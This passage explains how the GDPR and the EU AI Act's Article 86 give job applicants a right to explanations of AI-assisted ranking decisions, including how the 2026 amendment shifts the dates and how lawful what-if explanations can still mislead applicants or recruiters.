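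In a ranking, a what-if statement about one applicant can reveal something about another, a problem the judgment did not have to consider. If Muster knew the scoring formula, he could work out from his limit of €49,000 that Tranh has 23 points. When a company believes that an explanation contains other people's protected data or a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't deny access in every case that involves a trade secret.

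### The AI Act and its new dates

Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, someone affected by an AI-assisted decision can ask the organization that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right still applies when a human takes part in the decision.

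The Act also imposes duties on those who sell and use high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep technical documentation. They must also design systems so that employers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026 through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reports that the date for recruitment and other listed uses, such as education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

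The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The official text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. On this reading, the article's right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

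Article 86 may not yet help many applicants in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the part of the Act that was postponed. The Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts an employer's existing ranking software from Article 86 too, until it is significantly redesigned after December 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, which would affect a public service like VDAB if it used one.

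| Rule | Who benefits | When it applies to recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to meaningful information | People subject to solely automated decisions | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on a high-risk system | Formally since 2 August 2026, but perhaps not to existing systems |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Applicants, and recruiters who use the systems | From 2 December 2027, with exceptions for existing systems |

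### Lawful statements that readers can misunderstand

Suppose an employer's software had automatically rejected Çelebi, who then asked for an explanation. "You would have come first with five more years of experience" is short, uses plain language and shows how different data would have changed the result. A court might still find it insufficient, because it would not tell Çelebi that the system also used expected salary. Adding "or with an expected salary below €39,000" would fix this omission.

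The same requirement should help against statements that hide a bias, such as one that told Kenji about the extra year of experience but not about his race. However, he would have to suspect that something was missing before he could complain.

Çelebi could still misread the improved statement as a promise about the future. Neither the judgment nor Article 86 expressly requires the employer to explain that the calculation keeps the other applications the same, or that people with more experience usually ask for more money. That may not matter if Çelebi only wants to contest the decision, but an explanation that satisfies the court's requirements can still mislead someone who takes it as advice.

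Article 86 requires a different kind of explanation. If a recruiter saw the ranking and invited only Muster and Tranh, Çelebi is entitled to know what part the ranking played in that choice. What-if statements about the model can't explain this, because their calculation doesn't include the recruiter's decision.

For recruiters, the closest thing to a legal standard of comprehension is the future duty to ensure that they can interpret the output correctly. Adding an explanation may not be enough to meet it, since managers in the experiment with 410 participants rated a dashboard more highly after a what-if column appeared but did not answer more questions correctly. The Act's separate duty on AI literacy won't necessarily ensure that recruiters understand the output either. Since the amendment, employers have had to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't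 have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
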